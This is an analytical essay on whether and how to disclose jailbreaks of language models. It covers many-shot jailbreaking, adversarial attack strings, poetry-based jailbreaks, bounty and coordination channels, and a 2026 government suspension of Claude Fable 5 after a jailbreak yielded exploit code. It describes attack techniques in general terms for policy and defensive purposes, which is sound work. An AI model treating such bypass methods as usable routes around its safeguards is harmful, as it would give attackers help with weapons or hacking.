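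Many-shot jailbreaking offers some evidence that publication leads to better defences. When Anthropic described the attack in April 2024, it had tried further training as a defence, but this only delayed the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery published a more successful form of fine-tuning a year later, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues published a defence that needs no training.

Instead of publishing a jailbreak, a researcher could tell defenders privately. Only the company that runs a commercial model can retrain it or put a classifier around it, and there are few such companies. But a private briefing leaves out academics, small developers and businesses that rent a model, so the case for publishing depends on how much these groups can contribute. They can contribute most when the companies that run the models have no good fix, as in 2024.

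Publication also lets other researchers check the claim. Jailbreak research needs this more than most fields, since the same answers can produce very different success rates depending on the judge. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) adds that a "harmful" response has no formal definition, and that people increasingly devise attacks by hand. An attack that depends on one person's ingenuity is hard to repeat from a summary. However, only some competent outsiders need to see the prompts to check a claim.

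Customers and governments also have an interest in disclosure because they rely on the safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that policymakers, users and the wider public should be told that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to do so. This is a good argument for publishing results but a weak one for publishing prompts. A bank choosing a chat model needs to know that the model's safeguards failed, which layers were switched on and what got through, but it has little use for the prompt itself.

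Researchers most often defend publication by arguing that attackers will find a simple technique anyway. This argument has some force for repeated demonstrations, since Wei, Wang and colleagues had published a few-shot version the year before Anthropic's study. Attackers may also already know techniques that they haven't used. In *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, dlscience suggests that attackers have a reason to save strong jailbreaks for more capable models. If so, a researcher who independently finds and reports one of these jailbreaks may make it useless to an attacker who was saving it.

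However, a private report would do that just as well if the company acted on it. Even if somebody will eventually find a technique, publication makes it available sooner, and to people who would never have found it themselves.

### The case for holding back

Anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chat box, whereas turning a published software flaw into a working attack often takes skill. People with violent aims are also interested in jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning.

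Publishing a jailbreak method but withholding the prompt still leaves attackers some work to do, but it protects less than it used to. As AI systems get better at programming, it becomes easier to turn a clear description of an attack into a working one. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), for example, presents a system that converts published descriptions of jailbreaks into runnable code, so that others can test them all under the same conditions. The paper acknowledges that the system may also make the attacks easier to misuse at scale.

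Publication can also expose customers of companies that weren't warned. Repeated demonstrations worked on models from four companies, so a researcher who tells only one of them before publishing may put the other three companies' customers at risk. But publication, unlike private reports, warns every developer at once, including those the researcher didn't know were affected or couldn't contact. It therefore makes sense for researchers to test a jailbreak on other companies' models before publishing and to tell every company whose model is affected.

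The most serious objection to publishing is that in-context jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. When a company fixes a software flaw, it changes the faulty code, and the published attack stops working on every updated copy. In-context learning isn't faulty code, and although a company can train its model against one set of examples or block them with a classifier, an attacker can write others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that although disclosing software flaws often favours the defence, AI researchers can't assume that the same holds for their own work.

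Specialists disagree about how much difference this makes in practice. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions are partly right. A company can sometimes close a known route quickly, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Claude Fable 5, but the underlying model still learns from its prompt.

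A model on a company's own servers is even easier to update than ordinary software in one respect. Users don't have to install anything, so a new classifier protects all of them as soon as the company switches it on. But developers of models with downloadable weights can't recall the copies already in use, so an attack that works on those copies today will still work on them in five years.

### What three research teams decided

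Zou and colleagues, who published transferable attack strings in 2023, disclosed their research "in full". They argued that the techniques were straightforward to implement, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually discover them. They expected little additional harm at the time because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread, but thought the risk would grow as models began to act on their own.

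The researchers told the companies before publishing and expected the specific examples to stop working, but wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could adequately address the underlying weakness. To limit harm, they quoted only fragments of the attack strings. However, the method was public, so a reader who could run an open model could generate new strings.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account on the website of the security company Gray Swan, Zou, Wang and colleagues say that publication set off a "gold rush" of research into both jailbreaking and defence, with more than 400 citations in under a year. The team also released AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Wei, Wang and colleagues used a few months later to measure few-shot jailbreaks. That reuse is a better sign of scientific value than the citation count, which measures attention rather than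 safety. But the account offers no evidence about whether defenders gained more from the new research than attackers did.

Anthropic's 2024 decision to publish an attack is the most relevant to in-context jailbreaks. Before publishing, Anthropic shared the details confidentially with academics and competing companies and put some defences in place on its own systems. It gave four reasons for publishing. It wanted help because the attack was hard to fix, and it wanted developers and researchers to get into the habit of sharing such findings. It thought others would soon discover the attack independently, if they hadn't already. It also judged that models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, which made 2024 a good time to work on the problem.

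The last reason is the least convincing today. If someone now discovered a technique as general as many-shot jailbreaking, and it worked against a model as good at hacking as the one behind Claude Fable 5, publishing it would need a different justification. The reason still supports Anthropic's decision at the time, because developers had two years to work on the attack before models became so capable.

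In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, the third team (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models from nine providers. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe by their definition. They also had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into poems, which raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 8% to 43%. The idea is so simple that it raises the same question about disclosure, although it isn't an in-context jailbreak, since a poem teaches the model nothing.

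Bisconti and colleagues published the idea and the results but withheld the poems, printing a harmless one about baking instead. In WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), the team said they were being cautious because writing such poems was "probably easier than one might think". According to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, the team contacted all the companies before publishing, and only Anthropic replied.

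If the poems are easy to write, withholding them gives little protection, because an attacker can already learn what to try from the study's title. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that a person can reword a harmful request in countless ways. The 20 poems that the team wrote themselves would therefore also be of limited help to a company, which would have to block the style and not just those texts. They would still be of some use to an attacker, because according to Pierucci they worked better than the poems written by AI.

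The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision, writing in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, "They should release their data." He gave no further argument, but one possible reason is that turning a request into a poem could change what it asks for. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of change had inflated several success rates. Bisconti and colleagues checked that the AI-written poems stayed in the right category of harm, but outsiders can't tell whether the poems still ask for the same thing without reading them.

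The definition of success also matters, because an answer could count as unsafe if it merely went along with a harmful request, even without giving dangerous instructions. Bisconti and colleagues consider their labels conservative and think the true rates may be higher. They may be right, and others can inspect the judging because the judges were openly available models. But others can't check the rest of the experiment without the prompts.

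### Between secrecy and full release

Most researchers now choose something between silence and a working prompt.

| What the researcher releases | What outsiders can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results only | Sample sizes and arithmetic | Knowledge that an attack exists |
| Method, with prompts redacted | Whether the general idea works | A starting point |
| Everything, after a delay | The whole experiment, but later | A prompt that may no longer work |
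| Everything, to vetted researchers | The whole experiment, through a few people | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| Everything, at once | The whole experiment | A working prompt |

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has taken the most cautious approach with its jailbreak benchmark. It keeps the attack prompts secret, citing cybersecurity norms, and the benchmark's first version also doesn't name the models. This gives attackers very little help, but it also means customers can't use the results to choose a product. The AI Security Leaderboard from FAR.AI is more useful to them because it publishes an estimate of the cost of breaking each named model.

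Readers can learn a lot from aggregate results if the tables are detailed enough. The poetry study's abstract says that verse raised success rates up to 18 times, while its introduction says up to three times. The tables support the larger figure, since one model's rate rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. The introduction also says that people rated 5% of the outputs, but the methods section gives 600 out of about 60,000, which is 1%. Readers can find both errors without seeing the poems, and neither undermines the main result.

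However, nobody can extend the experiment from aggregate results alone. Each model's rate on the hand-written poems comes from just 20 attempts, too few for a precise figure. Another team could write its own poems, but if it got a different rate, nobody would know whether the models or the poems had caused the difference.

Redaction keeps more of the science. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks over several turns of conversation, names the general kinds of framing that worked but leaves out the exact wording, on the grounds that publishing it would help attackers more than research. It also withholds the descriptions of two of the harmful goals. Researchers can ask for the full material, so the study combines redaction with vetted access.

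The same author told none of the companies before publishing, because the kinds of framing were already well known and the study had found no new technical flaw. This decision is harder to defend, because a company may know that a type of attack exists without knowing that it works on the model it currently sells. Emailing the results to the companies would have taken almost no effort.

Vetted access requires somebody to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and an author who decides alone may favour colleagues or turn away critics. Anyone who receives the prompts could also leak them. These risks seem acceptable for attacks that unlock moderately harmful material, because even two or three independent checks would make a published rate much more believable.

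Delayed release comes from software security, where researchers traditionally gave a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. AI research has begun to adopt the practice. The slides of *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) outline a disclosure process that ends with releasing the details and crediting the researcher. According to the slides, venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology, have required disclosure since April 2025.

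Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose combining delay with permanent redaction. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or after a reasonable period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies. Under this proposal, researchers would publish less than Zou and colleagues did, but much more than the companies' current agreements allow.

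### Severity and the time to a fix

A simple model shows how the decision depends on severity and on the time a fix takes. Suppose that people who already know a jailbreak misuse it b times a week, and that publishing it would add a further a misuses a week. Without publicity, the company takes T₀ weeks to fix the problem, and with publicity it takes T₁. Publication reduces the total number of misuses only if

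(a + b)·T₁ < b·T₀

If few people know an attack (b = 1, a = 9) and the company would take 20 weeks to fix it on its own, publication does more good than harm only if it gets the problem fixed in under two weeks. If the attack is already widely known (b = 9, a = 1), a fix in under 18 weeks is enough. All these numbers are invented. The argument that attackers will find a technique anyway is sound insofar as publication does little damage when most of the likely attackers already have it.

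Severity doesn't appear in this inequality, because it multiplies both sides equally. It matters once the other benefits of publication come in, such as scientific knowledge and better-informed customers. Call their value V, and the average harm from one misuse s. Publishing is then worthwhile if

V > s·[(a + b)·T₁ − b·T₀]

If publicity only halves the time to a fix in the first example, from 20 weeks to 10, publication leads to 80 extra misuses. A good scientific result could easily be worth that if each misuse produces an insulting poem, but it is hard to think of a result that would be worth it if each one gives a novice real help with a chemical weapon.

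Reporting a jailbreak privately to the company is usually better than publishing it or staying silent, since it can speed up the fix without adding to the misuse. This holds only if the company acts on the report. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported in December that a researcher says one jailbreak still works and the company hasn't replied. A researcher in this position may come to see publicity as the only way to get a fix, and the threat of publicity gives companies a reason to respond to private reports.

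The hardest case is a severe jailbreak that nobody can fix soon. In software, a set deadline for publication puts pressure on the company, and the attack becomes mostly harmless once users update. With no fix in sight, the same deadline just sets the date the attack becomes public. It is probably better to publish that the safeguards fail, how badly and for how long, while keeping the method confidential. That still puts pressure on the company, or on a government deciding whether the product should stay on sale.

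In 2024, Anthropic treated the difficulty of a fix as a reason to publish, whereas here it is a reason for caution. The conclusions differ because Anthropic believed that no misuse of the models of the time could be catastrophic, so it could accept some extra misuse in return for help with the problem.

Publishing a jailbreak also makes it more severe, because more people learn of it. Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government assess how widely a jailbreak has spread, how many kinds of request it unblocks, whether it lasts through long conversations and tasks, and how dangerous the unlocked material is. Hayum's scale of spread ranks openly publishing a technique as less serious than openly publishing a prompt, which supports the compromise of describing the technique and redacting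 the prompt.

After the government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Hayum called for a standing process in which two federal agencies would reproduce reported jailbreaks, assess them and authorise public disclosure. Such agencies could judge the danger of a weapons-related answer better than most academics can. But he doesn't say whether independent researchers would need their permission to publish. If they did, the process could also delay findings that embarrass a company or the government without endangering anyone.

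### Is another attack paper worth writing?

Even a harmless paper may not be worth publishing if readers learn nothing from it. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post in the blog series of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Rando complains that jailbreak research has become a contest for slightly higher success rates. He compares it to ImageNet, the image-recognition test on which teams competed for years. He thinks a paper has little academic interest if it only exploits a known weakness a little better, rather than revealing a new kind. Researchers already know that fictional scenarios and encodings can jailbreak models, so another example of either adds little.

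The same goes for getting around a patch. If a company blocks one version of an attack and a small change makes it work again, this only confirms that the patch didn't fix the underlying weakness. Rando would rather see researchers break a defence that its developers claim is robust, or test new kinds of system, such as models that accept images or act as agents. He argues that small improvements hardly matter, noting that researchers still test robustness with the original attack by Zou and colleagues rather than its many slightly better successors.

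The literature partly supports him. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues found 29 names for a single method, which suggests that many authors either didn't know or didn't mention that others had described it first. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the 2023 attack strings, followed a similar rule in his early work on website security. In *Why I attack*, he recalls that he usually didn't publicise individual flaws, because other people had nothing to learn from them.

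By this standard, Anthropic's many-shot study was worth publishing even though few-shot versions already existed. It showed how the effect grows with the number of examples and why more of the usual safety training wasn't enough to stop it. A paper that only reported a higher success rate with a different set of examples would not meet the standard, and it would be the kind most useful to an attacker. A general explanation often teaches researchers more and helps attackers less than a working prompt does.

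Rando includes colleagues' objections. Some argue that authors are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers have to help, and that incremental papers train newcomers and build a community that may later make a breakthrough. He largely accepts this but would still point people towards more promising problems. Others told him that the field may be making progress, since commercial systems have become harder to break. He attributes most of the added difficulty to closed products with many hidden components, and warns that this secrecy makes it harder to tell whether anyone understands the problem better.

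That last point is also the best argument for continued independent testing. Davies and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have documented improvements in some companies' safeguards and the weaknesses that remain. Without independent testing, outsiders would have to take each company's word for both. Chang and colleagues also recommend that testers start again with each new pretraining run.

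Much of this work applies known methods to new products, so it would fail Rando's test for a conference paper, but it doesn't need to pass. A tester can send the prompts to the company, publish the success rate, how long the jailbreak took and the product version, and repeat the process for the next release.

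## What happens after a jailbreak is reported?

A researcher who reports a jailbreak has little control over what happens next. The company may fix the problem, close the report without a lasting fix, or never answer. In June 2026, a report about one model led the US government to impose restrictions that made the model unavailable to all users for almost three weeks. AI companies and governments have no agreed standard for responding to jailbreaks, so the outcome depends a lot on where the researcher sends the report and who else hears about it.

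### Where a finder can send a report

The simplest way to report a jailbreak is through the company's own inbox or web form. Anyone can use it, and sending an email doesn't normally require the finder to keep the jailbreak secret. The company makes no commitments when it receives a report. Its staff decide whether the report describes a real flaw, how urgent it is and when to close it, and they may never tell the finder what they decided.

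Bounty programmes pay only for the kinds of findings a company has chosen in advance. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the general bug bounty it opened in 2023, on the grounds that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that a company can fix directly. Companies have since run special bounties for jailbreaks, mostly on the most dangerous subjects. In one of these, Anthropic's early bounty for its safety classifiers, no participant got Claude to answer more than five of the ten forbidden questions, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*. The company can still learn from partial successes in a bounty like this.

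Companies that pay for jailbreaks often require secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy makes sense for a working prompt that helps with weapons, but an agreement this broad can also stop participants from telling the public that the safeguards failed, or from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms, which would solve most of this problem.

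A finder can also go to a coordinating body, which passes the report to every affected company and later publishes a notice. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software flaws for decades, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors its notices. In 2025 the center handled two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' products with almost the same wording. Its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April, lists when the center told each company.

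| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

According to the notice, various companies provided statements and changed their services, but its company-by-company record contains only one statement, from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. The notice also lists DeepSeek among the companies affected by the first jailbreak, but marks it "Not Affected" further down.

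So the centre could make sure companies heard about the problem, but not that they answered or fixed it. With ordinary software, a customer can usually check whether a patch has come out and which version contains it. But a company can change a chat model on its servers without telling anyone, and a jailbreak that fails today may have failed by chance. A notice marked "fixed" is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has repeated the test.

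A coordinator is still useful for in-context jailbreaks, since models from different companies can share the underlying weakness and one researcher is unlikely to have a contact at every affected company. The centre reached seven companies, although X had only 17 days before the notice came out. It rated each jailbreak as low severity on its own but warned that the number of affected products increased the risk. Its description gives no sign that either jailbreak depended on a model learning from examples.

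### Safe harbour and shared flaw reports

All these channels are based on the assumption that the finder was allowed to look for the jailbreak. Most companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and a researcher who breaks those terms could lose an account or, in the worst case, be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that this discourages independent safety testing and asked companies to make two voluntary commitments.

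One proposed protection for researchers is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to take legal action against research done in good faith and in line with accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Another, called a technical safe harbour, protects the researcher's account. To provide it, a company could let universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance, or give people whose accounts it suspends an explanation and a fair appeal.

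For jailbreak research, the second commitment may matter more in practice. Companies rely on monitoring to catch attackers who need many attempts, but a researcher measuring how an attack becomes more effective with more examples also sends many harmful-looking prompts. Monitoring software can't distinguish the two from the text alone. Advance vetting would let a company keep its monitoring strict for everyone else. It could also favour researchers at well-known institutions, since many jailbreakers have no institution and some don't use their real names.

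A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extended the proposal to what happens after someone finds a flaw. It recommends a standard report form that gives a company what it needs to reproduce the problem, including the system's version, the time of the test and the policy that the behaviour breaks. It recommends that companies set up disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for people who report them. It also calls for a shared centre to pass reports to every company and public body that may need them. Longpre and colleagues were particularly concerned about flaws that carry over from one model to another, which a report to one company does not fix in other companies' models.

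Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI widened its legal protection to cover some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research that its clients can adopt. Special bounties have become more common, but each company still chooses which subjects its bounties cover. There is also no shared centre for AI flaws that all the large developers have agreed to use. The CERT Coordination Center can do part of that job, but its 2025 notice shows how little it can do when companies don't respond.

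### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for approved customers. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. If that is correct, the finding reached the government through a conversation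 between senior people, outside the channels described above. Public accounts don't make clear whether Amazon had told Anthropic first.

The order arrived three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and threatened criminal charges. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

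The government cited its national security powers. Anthropic said that the letter didn't explain the specific concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

None of the public accounts shows that the Amazon technique was an in-context learning attack. They don't mention repeated demonstrations or a taught code, and Anthropic's description doesn't suggest either. The case is relevant because it shows what a report of any kind of jailbreak can now lead to.

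### The argument over the order

Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was not a good enough reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new model releases. It didn't object to the government having the power to block a release, but said that this power should come from a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts", and that the order had not met that test.

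Anthropic also disputed how dangerous the finding was. In its June statement, it said that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After fuller testing, it reported on 30 June that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one piece of exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

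This argument is strong for the reported outputs. An attacker could have got them from a weaker model than Fable 5, so the incident would score low for capability gain on the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards. The argument is weaker for the technique, because a method that first produces something harmless might produce something worse when aimed at a harder target. Anthropic says the technique only unlocked one borderline kind of request, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. That may well be right, but the claim comes from the company whose product was off the market, and outsiders can't check it without the report.

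Anthropic gave a copy of the report to at least one outsider, Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and specializes in disclosing software flaws. Anthropic asked for her opinion, and she said it was not paying her. According to her account of the report, which Willison (2026) relayed, she thought the model had done ordinary defensive work, the cycle of finding, fixing and testing that security teams go through every day. She believed developers couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison blamed decision-makers without technical knowledge. He wrote that they had been hearing for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

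Moussouris's argument resembles the one about in-context learning, since in both cases attackers exploit an ability that ordinary users also need. But it doesn't settle whether the government was wrong to act on 12 June. Officials knew by then that a model with exceptional hacking skills had failed in at least one way within days of its release, and they may not have known the extent of the failure. A short pause while experts checked would have been easier to defend than a recall with no stated end or conditions.

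The form of the order also fits the danger poorly. A rule against foreign users does not stop an American from using the same jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, millions of Americans would have kept access to the model whose safeguards the government distrusted. The rule also barred foreign security specialists from Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic had released for defensive work. The government probably used export controls because they could take effect at once.

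It was also unclear what would satisfy the government. On the blog, Willison quoted an Axios report that three senior Anthropic researchers were due to meet Commerce officials. The report noted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the outcome might depend on an "attitude fix" instead. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but if the source was right, no technical result could have guaranteed the model's return. That is a bad position for a company, and it leaves researchers not knowing how their evidence will be used.

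### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had examined the report with the government and Amazon and had trained its new classifier to block the technique. The fix took under three weeks. Software companies often get months to fix a flaw, but their main product is rarely off the market while they do it.

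According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lutnick said the models no longer needed an export licence. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company will give designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help test them. It will also provide computing power for government research and share its threat reports before publishing them. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms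 the severity.

For people who find jailbreaks, Anthropic's most important commitment is to notify the government when someone identifies a significant one. Officials may now also read findings that researchers report privately to Anthropic. Notifying the government could prevent a repeat of June, because officials would receive the company's technical assessment along with the claim. It could also discourage researchers who trust the company but not the government, especially those who aren't American.

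Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Quartz reported that the company saw the incident as evidence that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. A shared severity scale would help with that, but it wouldn't oblige a government to follow its ratings. Hayum's proposal for a standing federal process addresses the government's role more directly, because it would settle in advance which agencies examine a report.

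### When finders keep quiet

The suspension gave people who find jailbreaks a new reason not to report them. In July 2026 Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing techniques, claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but withheld it for fear of more bans. Outsiders can't test the claim while the technique stays secret, and "universal" can mean that it works on anything from a few kinds of request to nearly all of them. Pliny's reason is believable, though, because people who jailbreak models often like using them, and in June every user of Fable 5 lost access because of a single finding.

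Withholding a technique from the public is sensible if it really is universal. But a finder who expects the company to tell the government, and the government to respond with a ban, may not tell the company either. How much that matters depends on how many people find the same jailbreak. Suppose, with invented figures, that each finder independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. With ten finders, the company has a 97% chance of hearing from at least one. If fear of a ban cuts each finder's chance to 5%, the company's chance falls to 40%. With only two finders, it falls from 51% to about 10%. Fear therefore reduces the company's chance of a report proportionally more for rare jailbreaks, which the company is also least likely to discover without help.

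Public claims can also be hard to verify. In June, Anthropic rejected another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* found that neither side had published the full technical record and that no independent party could confirm either account. It added that people tend to settle such disputes by deciding which side to trust. A coordinator with access to the prompt, the answers and the company's logs could settle many of these disputes in a day or two without publishing anything dangerous.

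### A complaint about reports marked "resolved"

In December 2026, iGuRu.gr described another complaint, from a researcher who did report his findings but says that Anthropic stopped answering him. He is apparently Dave Kuszmar, whom the CERT Coordination Center credited in 2025 (as "Kuzsmar") with reporting Inception, the first of the two jailbreaks it described. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarises an article he wrote in July for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, in which he called for slower deployment of AI systems, more transparency and large-scale safety research.

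According to iGuRu.gr, he and colleagues found seven jailbreaks that got dangerous information from various models, including instructions for making drugs and advice on enriching uranium. Claude was vulnerable to two of them. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company sold shares to the public, he tried Inception again, and he says exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the share sale to 19 November, so he ran the test in the middle of that month, some 20 months after the CERT Coordination Center first notified Anthropic. He says his emails about it went unanswered.

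His account is only a claim until Anthropic replies or somebody else repeats the test. It omits what Claude wrote, which version he tested and which safeguards were on.

If the account is accurate, negligence is only one possible explanation. "Resolved" may have meant only that staff had closed the report. Anthropic may have fixed the problem in the model it was selling at the time and lost the fix in a later one, as Chang and colleagues' experiments on repeated pretraining suggest can happen. Or it may have decided that the answers weren't dangerous enough to block. Anthropic could easily have explained any of these in a short reply.

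Kuszmar argues that even the most basic blocklist would have stopped the prompts. Attackers can get around a blocklist by changing a few words, but he has a point about how the company handles reports. A company that keeps every reported prompt can test them all on each new model before release, at almost no cost. If one works again, the company will know that a fix has been lost, even if blocking that exact text wouldn't restore it.

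The changes Anthropic announced in June may not help with a complaint like this one, because its new HackerOne programme accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, whereas Kuszmar's examples concern drugs and weapons. The broad disclosure programmes that Longpre and colleagues proposed would cover both kinds of jailbreak. A deadline for replying would also help, as would telling the finder what "resolved" means, which models the fix covers and when the company last tested the fix.
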